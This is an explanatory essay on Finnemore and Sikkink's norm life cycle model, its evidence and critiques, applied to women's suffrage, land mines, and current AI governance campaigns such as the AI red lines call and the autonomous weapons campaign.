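# The norm life cycle and its use in analysing AI governance

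## What a norm is, and what the 1998 article set out to explain

The norm life cycle is a model of how standards of behaviour arise and spread among states. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set it out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), an article in the journal *International Organization*. In their account, promoters first persuade a group of states to adopt a new norm. Once enough states have adopted it, it spreads quickly through the rest, and eventually states follow it without much thought. Votes for women and the ban on anti-personnel land mines are two of their main examples. The study of norms has since grown into what Gholiagha, Orchard and Wiener (2026), in *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations*, describe as a sub-discipline with its own concepts and methods. How norms emerge, change and disappear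 remains one of its central questions.

### A standard with an "ought" in it

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, doctors or soldiers, and they report general agreement on this definition. A norm in this sense is a single standard. Sovereignty is a bundle of norms and practices, as slavery was. Political scientists often speak of each as if it were one norm, which hides how the contents of the bundle changed over time.

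The most important word in the definition is "appropriate". Opening an umbrella when it rains is a fairly predictable regularity, but it isn't a norm, because nobody thinks worse of a neighbour who doesn't. A norm adds a shared judgement that people ought to act in a certain way, a quality Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness". They borrow a formula from the political scientist James Fearon: good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B and C. The community that holds this judgement shows it by disapproving of or stigmatising people who break the norm. It praises people who follow the norm, or doesn't react at all once everyone takes the norm for granted.

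A norm need not be good, although the people who promote it believe it is. Slaveholders, and many people who held no slaves, believed slavery was appropriate, and Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that it could have existed without that belief.

Because the judgement has to be shared, nobody can create a norm by announcing one. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, makes this point against policy writers who call almost any proposal a norm. The United States government argued for some time against hacking foreign companies for commercial gain, but by Finnemore's account a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Finnemore also distinguishes norms from principles and laws. A principle, such as the claim that information ought to be free, states a goal without saying who must do what. Governments often find principles easier to agree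 on because nobody can hold them to account for duties that haven't been assigned. A law assigns duties, but it may lack the shared belief. Finnemore cites Saudi Arabia, which has signed the UN convention on discrimination against women, as a case of formal agreement without that belief. Many strong norms also have no legal standing, including the ones programmers hold about what counts as good software.

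### Detecting a norm apart from compliance

A researcher who inferred a norm from behaviour could not then use it to explain that behaviour without circular reasoning, and would also miss every norm that some actors break. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore separate a norm's existence from compliance with it and look for evidence in what actors say. When people share a sense of what ought to happen, those who depart from it tend to explain why, which leaves a record.

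The 1998 article's example is the American position on land mines in Korea. On 17 September 1997 President Bill Clinton explained why the United States would not sign the treaty banning anti-personnel mines that other governments had just negotiated in Oslo. Part of his explanation, in the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), was military. Some 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul, and mines would slow an attack until reinforcements came. But Clinton also said that the mines lay where there were no villages and no civilians, and so were not "creating the problem we are trying to address in the world". The White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997), issued the same day, added that fences and signs marked the minefields, South Korean troops watched over them, and any American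 mine outside them would destroy itself within 15 days.

The fences do nothing to stop an invasion, so they matter only to an audience that objects to mines because mines kill civilians. By mentioning the fences, the administration showed that it knew the objection and expected others to hold it. A reporter then asked whether it pained Clinton to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq, which would not be signing either. Clinton answered in terms of identity, or what kind of state the United States is. "No, we're not in their company," he said, and pointed to the 1.5 million mines the United States had already destroyed.

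The United States still had to defend the exception 17 years later. The Obama administration aligned its policy with the treaty's key requirements everywhere outside the Korean Peninsula (White House, *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy*, 2014). According to Human Rights Watch (2014), campaigners replied that a geographic exception was no more acceptable than in 1997, when America's allies rejected its request for one.

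A justification shows that the speaker expects an audience to share a standard, but not that the speaker shares it. The definition of a norm does not require the speaker to share it, and Finnemore observes that people can dislike a norm and still feel pressure to follow it, as many do with neckties. Silence is harder to interpret, because people do not discuss a norm that everyone has absorbed or one that does not exist. Finnemore and Sikkink encounter this problem in a footnote about *International Organization*, which had published one article on gender or women in its first fifty years. They suggest that scholars may have absorbed a norm that the topic did not belong there, so that it never occurred to anyone to submit a paper, but simple lack of interest would have left the same record. Looking for justifications therefore works best as a test for norms that are still spreading or in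 dispute.

### Why change was the hard part

Scholars of international politics commonly studied norms in the 1950s and 1960s. Norms then fell out of favour, first because they were hard to measure and later because economic models, which usually assumed that actors pursue only material goals, became fashionable. Interest revived in the 1980s, and much of the new work came from constructivists, who explain world politics by shared ideas as well as by armies and wealth.

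Constructivists could explain order rather well. If states share a view of how a state behaves, and behave accordingly, the pattern holds. But this explanation has no obvious place for change. Saying that governments do what is appropriate does little to explain why something considered appropriate in 1850 was a disgrace by 1950. Realists, who explain politics by the distribution of power, had a similar difficulty, but they could point to shifts in the balance of power. Finnemore and Sikkink wanted an equivalent explanation based on ideas, and they found it in shifts of norms. In the same journal issue, the constructivist John Ruggie asked researchers to identify the small-scale practices that can transform the system as a whole, and the life cycle is Finnemore and Sikkink's attempt to do so.

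### The three stages

In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs win over an initial group of states. These are people or organisations that work to persuade others to accept a new norm, and the campaign group or UN agency through which they act is called their organizational platform. The second stage, the norm cascade, begins once adoption passes a tipping point. The norm then spreads rapidly as adopters use praise, censure and incentives to bring in other states, a process called socialization. In the third stage, internalization, states take the norm for granted and follow it almost automatically.

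| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs with organizational platforms | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
| Norm cascade | States that have adopted the norm, international organisations, networks of norm entrepreneurs | Among the states that follow: legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialization |
| Internalization | Professions and the bureaucracies they staff | Little conscious motive | Habit and professional training |

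The term "norm cascade" comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) used it, along with "norm entrepreneur", to describe changes within a society. In his account, many people privately dislike a norm but conform because dissent is risky. A small shock makes dissent less risky and some of them speak up, which makes it safer for others to follow, until people who stay loyal to the old norm draw disapproval. Sunstein had in mind events such as the attack on apartheid and the fall of communism, where change came faster than people's public statements would have suggested. Finnemore and Sikkink describe the same curve but explain it differently. In their version, states give way because they want to belong to a society of states and to stand well in it, so the latecomers need not have secretly favoured the norm all along.

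A norm need not complete the cycle, and many never reach the tipping point. Those that do become the established standard that promoters of later norms have to argue against. Finnemore and Sikkink also use the stages to resolve, or at least ease, some disagreements among researchers. For example, two scholars may disagree about whether people follow norms by choice or by habit because one has studied a new norm and the other a norm that everybody has long accepted.

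### Two logics of action

*The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998), published in the same issue of the journal, sets out the standard terms for that disagreement. Under a logic of consequences, actors compare their options by the likely results for their own objectives, aware that others are doing the same. Under a logic of appropriateness, actors work out what kind of situation they are in, which of their identities applies, and what the rules attached to that identity require.

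A diplomat would offer incentives to a government that calculates, but with a government that follows rules, it may work better to offer a different reading of the situation, or of what sort of country it governs. March and Olsen stress that most decisions contain some of both logics, and Clinton's remarks on Korea do too. The estimate of how far mines would slow a North Korean advance belongs to the logic of consequences, while "We're not in their company" belongs to the logic of appropriateness.

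March and Olsen review several accounts of how the two logics combine. The clearer logic may prevail, so that a state calculates when its aims are precise and its role is vague, and follows the rule when its role is definite and its prospects are unclear. Other scholars assign the major decision to one logic and the details to the other, though they disagree about which gets which. Purists treat one logic as a case of the other, seeing rules only as a way to reduce bargaining, or calculation only as the rule that certain roles prescribe. In the developmental account, which is closest to the life cycle, actors enter a relationship for what they can get out of it, gain experience, come to act by rule, and pass the rules on to their successors.

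Finnemore and Sikkink likewise hold that different logics dominate different stages, but they do not describe a simple shift from calculation to rule-following. During emergence, the logic of appropriateness explains rather little because actors still dispute what counts as appropriate. During a cascade, the two logics are hard to distinguish because a government that adopts a norm for esteem might be protecting its reputation, or might be doing what it believes a liberal state does. Appropriateness operates alone only once a norm is internalized, and by then actors are hardly choosing at all. Before then, appropriateness leaves plenty of room for choice, because rules conflict and someone has to decide which duty takes priority.

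### Promoters who calculate

Finnemore and Sikkink think it is a mistake to set norms against rationality, as many scholars did in the 1990s. The campaigners in the studies they reviewed held strong moral convictions and were also very good at matching means to ends. Finnemore and Sikkink call what these campaigners do "strategic social construction", because they calculate carefully how to change what other people want.

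Land mines show how strategic social construction differs from ordinary bargaining. Suppose a government keeps its mines because it cares about defence and gives no weight to civilian deaths. A negotiator could offer to pay for replacement weapons, which changes the government's options. An expert could argue that the mines do not work well, which changes its beliefs. Human Rights Watch made this argument in 2014, citing retired American officers, some of them former commanders in Korea, who saw little or no military value in using mines there. In both cases the government still wants what it wanted before. Strategic social construction tries to change what the government wants, so that it comes to care about civilian deaths or the shame of causing them.

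Game theory handles the calculating half of this well. It can also give actors a taste for status or for the welfare of others, since rational choice theory does not restrict people to material goals. But it does not explain how underlying preferences change during play. The editors of the journal's special issue had proposed a division of labour in which constructivists explain where preferences come from and rational choice theorists take over once they are fixed. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that this order is wrong in many of the most important cases, because strategic actors produced the shared understandings in the first place, such as those about who may vote or who counts as a person. They suggest that analysis could run in either direction, depending on the question. Persuasion is central to their account, but they admit that the field had "no good way of treating it theoretically".

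It is also hard to tell from outside why a government follows a norm. One that gives up its mines because it has come to care about civilians looks much like one that gives them up because it is tired of censure. Finnemore and Sikkink partly accept this, noting that following a norm can be self-interested, depending on how one specifies the interests. A change of policy alone will therefore rarely show that a promoter has changed what a government wants. Showing that requires closer evidence of how officials reasoned.

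### The evidence behind the model

Finnemore and Sikkink built their argument inductively from existing research in political science, law, economics, sociology and psychology, some of it their own, and ran no new study for the article. Most of the studies of how norms begin reconstructed single cases step by step. The research on how norms later spread also included statistical work, such as an analysis by Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan of when countries gave women the vote.

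Most of the article's examples come from two deliberately chosen fields, women's rights (mainly suffrage) and the laws of war. Norms about women's rights often conflicted with strongly held domestic norms, and states had no obvious interest in promoting them. The laws of war restrict governments in matters of security, where one would least expect norms to matter. If norms make a difference in these two fields, it is harder to dismiss their influence elsewhere.

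The article also offers hypotheses, for later testing, about which norms will succeed. One is that states that feel insecure about their international standing will adopt new norms most eagerly. A study cited in the article uses this idea to explain why Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees. Another hypothesis is that clear and specific norms will do better than vague ones. A third is that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, and norms of legal equality, will spread especially well across cultures. This last idea comes from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck. It would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, with many of the same organisers, never reached a tipping point. Richard Price, who had studied the prohibition of chemical weapons, had already criticised the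 idea. He argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states still use, so their intrinsic horror cannot account for the ban.

Temperance is one of the few failed norms in the article, and having so few is a real weakness in its evidence. A model built mainly from norms that spread can describe how norms succeed, but it is much less useful for judging how likely they are to succeed. Finnemore wrote in 2017 that failure "may even be the dominant outcome". Suffrage and land mines also cannot serve as an independent test of the three stages, since the stages were partly drawn from them. A fair test needs norms that the authors had not seen, including some that stalled.

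## Emergence: how promoters build a norm and opponents resist it

Armies are supposed to treat medics and wounded soldiers as neutral. Finnemore and Sikkink trace this norm to one man, Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in northern Italy in 1859. Within five years, he and a few colleagues had secured a treaty. Their campaign is a convenient example because it went through each step of the emergence stage in order.

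### From Solferino to the Geneva Convention

Armies had long left wounded men on battlefields. In an 1862 book, Dunant described the wounded abandoned at Solferino and presented their treatment as a wrong that governments could prevent. Theorists of social movements call this framing, which means choosing words and images that change how people understand a situation. Promoters always have rivals, and Dunant's were commanders who regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. His group had to persuade them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning.

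The words promoters use for a practice can affect how much support they win. Campaigners against female genital mutilation won little support while they called the practice "female circumcision", because many people think well of male circumcision. They won more once they spoke of mutilation and of violence against women, which connected their cause to human rights. Other promoters deliberately act in ways considered inappropriate. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences, broke the windows of government buildings and went on hunger strike. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that such acts can be powerful, especially when the people who commit them are shunned or punished. The suffragists also had to win over other women, most of whom did not at first think the vote was in their interest.

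Dunant's organisational platform was a committee founded in Geneva in 1863 solely to promote this cause, which became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Many promoters instead work from standing organisations that also have other purposes, and those organisations shape the norms they promote. At the World Bank, for example, many staff economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify the costs and benefits, and so could not justify anti-poverty projects as "good economics". But a standing organisation has money and leverage over weak states, while a network of campaigners facing powerful states rarely has either and must rely on persuasion.

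Twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and Finnemore and Sikkink consider the support of France and Britain essential to its near-universal acceptance in Europe. Writing a norm into rules settles what counts as a violation. The convention gave protected people and hospitals a red cross on a white background so that soldiers could recognise them. Written rules also help states coordinate their disapproval, as when they imposed sanctions and weapons inspections on Iraq after the Gulf War. Most norms must be written into rules before they can spread widely, but women's suffrage began to spread quickly without this.

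### The call for AI red lines

Finnemore and Sikkink left others to test their hypotheses about which norms succeed, and a recent campaign offers a new case. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. They ask governments to agree on red lines, meaning bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow in any circumstances, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. One campaign cannot settle whether the hypotheses are right, but it shows how much an observer can learn from them before the outcome is known.

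The campaign does poorly on clarity, by choice. Its organisers ask for "clear and verifiable" red lines but endorse none in particular, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Until the red lines are defined, a government can hardly violate them. The organisers' examples vary a lot in precision. A ban on handing nuclear launch authority to AI is easy to understand, but a ban on mass manipulation by systems whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" would first need a measure of persuasion that governments accept. The vagueness did allow PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to sign the same text.

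The hypothesis about bodily harm requires a short causal chain between the act and the injury, as when a soldier lays a mine and a child steps on it. Norms against smoking and drinking may have gained strength similarly, once people learned about secondhand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome. The proposed red lines on AI-generated sexual abuse images of children and on weapons that kill without human control (the subject of a separate campaign) fit the hypothesis well. The red lines on self-replicating AI and on help with weapons of mass destruction concern harm to far more people, but the chain from training a model to somebody's death is long, and most of the harm is still hypothetical.

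Richard Price's objection that chemical weapons are not intrinsically worse than others is a reason not to rely too heavily on Finnemore and Sikkink's hypothesis. Price attributed the ban to an older prohibition on poison, with which people associated chemical weapons. Yet he also found that campaigners against land mines had successfully used graphic images of injuries, and Finnemore and Sikkink take the speed of that campaign as support for their hypothesis. The two findings are compatible if promoters can use terrible injuries to build support but still have to connect them to something people already condemn.

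One hypothesis is that new norms are more likely to succeed when they fit existing ones, and the red lines campaign has worked hard to show that its proposals do. Its organisers cite the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, a 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans should control nuclear weapons, and a 2021 UNESCO recommendation, adopted by 193 states, against social scoring and mass surveillance. But for the red lines most specific to advanced AI, against systems that replicate themselves or that nobody can shut down, the organisers cite statements by scientists and civil society groups, not by governments.

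Finnemore and Sikkink attribute prominence mainly to states that others regard as successful and want to imitate. The campaign's prominent backers are individuals, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Former ministers can help the campaign gain access to governments but cannot commit them. Serving leaders have since moved in the same direction without adopting the campaign's demand. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September 2026 leaders from more than twenty countries, but not France, signed a call for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems.

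Finally, a crisis can discredit old ideas and lead governments to look for new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink were thinking of wars and depressions, which can discredit the ideas associated with the losing side or blamed for the economic failure. AI has caused growing alarm, but no crisis comparable to a world war or a depression has yet discredited the way governments handle it.

### What has become of the call

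The organisers planned for states to endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and for a UN dialogue in Geneva in July to produce a fuller list. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. In their own account of the first months, the organisers report six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from over twenty, but no commitment by any government to a specific red line. They stress that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, came up at every workshop. This is weak evidence of convergence, since people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour having some, and they can agree on a list of topics without agreeing on what to forbid.

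The idea has gained support at the United Nations. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and to work toward a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*). But Guterres was still making this appeal five weeks before the campaign's deadline, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports a timeline that extends well past it.

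OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have made a softer commitment by signing a Paris Call promoted by French President Emmanuel Macron. They promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, which comes close to one of the proposed red lines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, which co-runs the red lines campaign, objected that the text is too weak. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories reaffirm a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI. This is a principle in Finnemore's sense, a goal that leaves open who must do what.

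### The making of a norm as well as its wording

Much of the argument over red lines is about their content. In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), Finnemore and the legal scholar Duncan Hollis found the same preoccupation among people who wanted norms for cyberspace. They write that most projects treated a norm as a product. Experts would settle the text, announce it, and expect behaviour to change. Finnemore and Hollis argue that how people make a norm matters as much as its content. A rule about encryption will develop differently depending on whether states issue it at the UN, engineers adopt it in an industry association, or privacy activists draft it, because each group brings different members, habits and means of persuasion.

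Promoters choose where to place a norm as well as how to word it. They can attach it to an existing institution, as governments did when they added cybersecurity technology to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls. Or they can set up a new forum, which brings different possibilities and problems. The red lines campaign has left this choice open and could pursue either a General Assembly resolution or a coalition of willing states.

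Finnemore and Hollis note that earlier research mostly followed promoters who knew what they wanted and could state it precisely. Where technology changes fast, as it does in AI, preferences shift too, and people must keep reinterpreting whatever norm they agreed on. Finnemore and Hollis do not recommend a particular process or predict that a good one will succeed. They apply existing social science to cybersecurity and do not compare campaigns that differed only in process, so their work is better evidence that process matters than of how much it matters.

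### The advantages of saying no

Opponents hardly appear in the account so far. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2015) criticises this omission, arguing that the life cycle and the studies that followed it gave promoters a special status and neglected norm antipreneurs, the actors who defend an existing norm against a proposed new one. Because of this neglect, scholars mostly studied norms that spread, and so saw resistance mainly where it had failed. They also tended to study liberal norms and to portray Western promoters as enlightened teachers of everyone else.

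Opponents of a new norm, or antipreneurs, have an easier job than its promoters. A promoter has to show both that the present arrangement is wrong and that the proposed replacement would work, while an opponent can win by defeating either argument. Opponents can easily call warnings alarmist, and psychological research suggests that most people stick with the status quo unless it fails catastrophically. A new norm is also easy to criticise because it is unproven.

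Formal rules can add to these advantages. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits only by a three-quarters vote. Opponents of whaling brought in new members, raising the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and then won a vote to set commercial quotas at zero. Japan, until then a defender of the status quo, became the challenger and needed a three-quarters vote itself. In 2015 Bloomfield estimated that Japan needed about 45 new allies to reverse the decision. The true figure was nearly twice that. The 89 members were split evenly, so 45 recruits would have given the pro-whaling side only two-thirds of the vote.

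Bloomfield also improves on the hypothesis about crises by noting that a crisis can help either side. The "responsibility to protect" is the idea that other states may step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Its supporters celebrated a precedent in 2011, when the Libyan government fell six months after the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians there. The country then descended into chaos, which gave opponents of intervention their best argument in years.

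The most powerful opponent of limits on AI has been the American president, Donald Trump. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The red lines organisers had listed his vice president, JD Vance, among the leaders who support binding international guardrails. Bloomfield designed the concept for cases where opponents defend an entrenched status quo. This case does not quite fit, because no long-standing norm entitles a country to build AI without limits. But Trump's objection appeals to sovereignty, which is one of the most entrenched norms, and most international institutions let states withhold their consent.

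Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged opposition, writing that new norms "never enter a normative vacuum" and must compete in a "highly contested normative space". Bloomfield recognises this but argues that they left the people who resist, and their methods, undeveloped. That criticism seems fair, because their account of emergence describes what promoters want, where they work and how they persuade, but does not do the same for opponents. Adding antipreneurs to the first stage would be a modest fix, but it would not correct the choice of cases, which requires studies of norms that failed.

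### Presidents and companies as promoters

Another criticism, from Orchard and Wiener (2023) in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, is that the life cycle includes norm entrepreneurs only at the start and only as outsiders trying to influence states, which it treats as single actors. They argue that states can also be promoters, as can people inside government, such as an American president, who has authority and means of persuasion that no campaign group can match.

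The charge about timing is overstated. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how the Red Cross kept working after the first Geneva Convention, helping states teach the new rules to their soldiers and publicising violations. The point about states is stronger. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, some of the victors wanted to plunder France as France had plundered them. Britain argued against it and prevailed, which the political scientist Wayne Sandholtz treats as a turning point for the norm against wartime looting. Macron's Paris Call is a recent example of a head of state promoting norms.

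Companies are harder to classify. Finnemore and Sikkink mention them mostly as targets, as when activists pressed McDonald's to give up its clamshell sandwich containers. But a company can also argue publicly for a standard, as Apple did in 2016 when it refused a court order to bypass the security of a terrorist's iPhone and asked the public to consider the implications.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that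 the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that the slowdown would reduce the value of a paid subscription.

The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing on "collective restraint", but not to a company that slows down alone or to companies that ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. This is awkward for any firm that wants to promote a norm, because it needs its peers to declare publicly that restraint is right, and the plaintiffs present such declarations as evidence of an illegal deal. Their claims are only allegations, but the prospect of a lawsuit may still keep other executives quiet.

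Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

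## Tipping points and cascades: from women's suffrage to autonomous weapons

Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative hypotheses about when a norm reaches its tipping point. The first is that tipping rarely occurs before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. The second is that some states matter more than others, so which states adopt the norm early can be more important than how many do.

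The one-third figure is a minimum, so a norm may pass it and still stall. Only a norm that cascaded before reaching it would count against the hypothesis.

A state is critical if the norm's practical aim is compromised without it, or if its moral standing sways others. France and Britain were probably critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. South Africa under Nelson Mandela influenced other governments, especially in Africa, through its moral standing. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them. The norm against mines spread even though the United States, which had at first supported a ban, refused to join the treaty.

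This lets an analyst decide after the event which states were critical. The idea of critical states also suits some norms better than others. Women in Finland can vote whether or not women in France can. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to adopt women's suffrage, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. An army that gives up a weapon, by contrast, has reason to care whether its rivals do the same.

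### Why governments follow

Before the tipping point, governments seldom adopt a norm unless a strong movement at home demands it, but afterwards many adopt it without that demand. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that adopters actively press other governments to join, which makes other scholars' earlier comparison to contagion too passive. They suggest three motives for giving in to this pressure.

Governments want legitimation. A government that others call a rogue state loses trust abroad and may also lose authority at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what foreigners say about it. Finnemore and Sikkink think this helps explain the changes of regime in South Africa, Latin America and southern Europe.

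A second motive is conformity, or the wish to show that one belongs. In some psychological experiments, people say things that are plainly wrong to avoid contradicting their group. The last motive is esteem. Leaders sometimes follow a norm to earn personal respect from others and to keep their self-respect. Campaigners exploit this by publicising the gap between a leader's words and actions.

All of this comes from research on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that generalising from people to states is difficult. They also do not try to tell the motives apart, although each implies a somewhat different pattern of adoption. If legitimation matters most, governments with shaky support at home should adopt the norm early. If conformity matters most, a government should respond more to its neighbours and allies than to the total number of adopters worldwide. Esteem should influence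 leaders who are proud of running a liberal state more than those who enjoy defying foreign opinion.

### Twenty states, then forty-eight

The main statistical evidence is the study of women's suffrage by Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, as Finnemore and Sikkink report it. It took 82 years from the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848, an early landmark of the American women's movement, for 20 countries to give women the vote. Those 20 were about a third of the countries that existed in 1930. Another 48 followed over the next twenty years. The rate rose roughly tenfold, from about 0.24 countries a year to 2.4.

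The starting date exaggerates the contrast because it includes 45 years of campaigning before any country gave women the vote in national elections. New Zealand was the first to do so, in 1893. If the count starts then, the earlier rate is about one country every two years, and the increase is between fourfold and fivefold.

The figures also imply that some of the later adopters were new countries. If 20 states were a third of the total in 1930, only about 40 were left, yet another 48 adopted women's suffrage by 1950, so at least eight or so were probably not independent in 1930. A new state writes its electoral law from scratch and has no all-male electorate to overturn. It may well copy the prevailing model, which would be a sign of the norm's influence but not of socialization, which means turning a norm breaker into a follower.

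War is another common cause. France gave women the vote in 1944, Italy in 1945, and Japan in 1945 under American occupation. All three were replacing defeated or discredited governments, and each could have made this decision without the others' influence. Slower changes, such as more schooling and paid work for women, might have had a similar effect. If a few countries are ready for a reform early, most somewhat later and a few very late, adoptions will speed up in the middle even if no country influences another.

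These explanations account less easily for the change in the role of domestic pressure. Every country that adopted women's suffrage before 1930 did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but some later adopters faced none. New and occupied states may account for part of this change, but the change is still better evidence of a cascade than the steepness of the curve is.

### From 60 supporters to over 120 signatures

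By May 1997, 60 states, again about a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines. Finnemore and Sikkink write that a cascade followed and that 124 states "ratified" the treaty that December, but they must mean "signed". The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997, and over 120 states signed it that month. Ratification is a later step, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, and the fortieth came in September 1998.

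The error matters because the two figures count different things. Sixty governments said they supported a ban, and more than 120 later signed the treaty. Neither act is the same as giving up mines for good, and some states have since withdrawn. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful proxy for critical mass, but the mine treaty entered into force in March 1999, over a year after the surge that the tipping point is supposed to explain.

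The surge has simpler explanations. In October 1996 Canada had invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty, so signatures were bound to bunch at that date. France and Britain decided to support the treaty in mid-1997, within weeks of the total reaching 60, so the case cannot show whether the surge came from the number of supporters or from the arrival of two important producers. Both countries had also just elected new governments, and their decisions may owe more to domestic politics than to pressure from earlier adopters.

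### A tipping point that nobody can predict

Finnemore and Sikkink concede the most serious weakness. In their view, statistical research supports the existence of tipping points, but scholars had not produced "a theoretical account for why norm tipping occurs" or a way to predict where and when it would. At the tipping point, they write, enough states, and enough critical ones, have endorsed the norm to change what it means to be a respectable state, but this description does not specify how many are enough.

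An example that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, adapted here to states, shows why the threshold is hard to find. Suppose there are 100 states, and each adopts a norm once a certain number of others have. The first needs no earlier adopters, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first state adopts, then the second, and eventually all 100 do. Now suppose the second state needs two earlier adopters instead of one. The first state adopts and no others follow, so a small change in one state's requirement has prevented the whole cascade. A general threshold of one third could hold only if states' requirements were distributed in much the same way for every norm, and there is no obvious reason why they should be.

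Researchers can at least test past cascades more carefully. *Quantitative Approaches and Theory Evaluation in Norms Research* (2025), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations*, recommends event history analysis, also known as survival analysis, which examines whether and when each government adopts a norm. The researcher takes every state that has not yet adopted and estimates its chance of doing so in a given year. A new country joins the analysis at independence, so growth in the number of states no longer looks like growth in the norm's appeal. A common form of the model is:

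h = h₀(t) × exp(aM + bN + cW)

Here h is the rate at which a state that has not yet adopted the norm adopts it in year t, and h₀(t) is a baseline shared by all states. For suffrage, M could be the strength of the domestic movement, N the number of neighbours and allies that have already adopted, and W whether the state is newly independent or has just lost a war. If the coefficient b on N remains positive with M and W in the model, earlier adopters seem to have independently influenced later ones. In a cascade, the coefficient a on M should also be smaller after the tipping point, because domestic movements matter less by then.

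The effect of the worldwide number of adopters is harder to test. That number is the same for every state in a given year, so the model cannot easily separate its effect from that of anything else that changed that year. A positive b also cannot show whether a government wanted esteem or feared sanctions. The chapter suggests combining the method with case studies, which the method can help researchers select. For example, a country that adopted much earlier than its characteristics would predict would be a good one to examine.

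### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants a treaty on these weapons. Governments almost unanimously credit civil society with getting the subject onto the UN's agenda. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign with the successful ones against land mines and blinding laser weapons, and concluded that it was following a strategy designed for a different kind of weapon.

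| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before rules | Almost none | Widespread | Limited so far |
| Campaigners' main argument | Soldiers lose their sight for life | Mines kill and maim civilians | Machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers |
| Forum | UN weapons convention | Separate treaty talks | UN weapons convention |
| Decisions | Consensus | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Consensus |
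| Result | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 | No treaty negotiations by November 2026 |

A mine is a simple object with an obvious victim, whereas autonomy is an abstract feature that many kinds of weapon can have, and it is less clear that autonomous weapons must break the laws of war. Technical progress could also undermine the claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to argue instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. They also recommended calling for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban.

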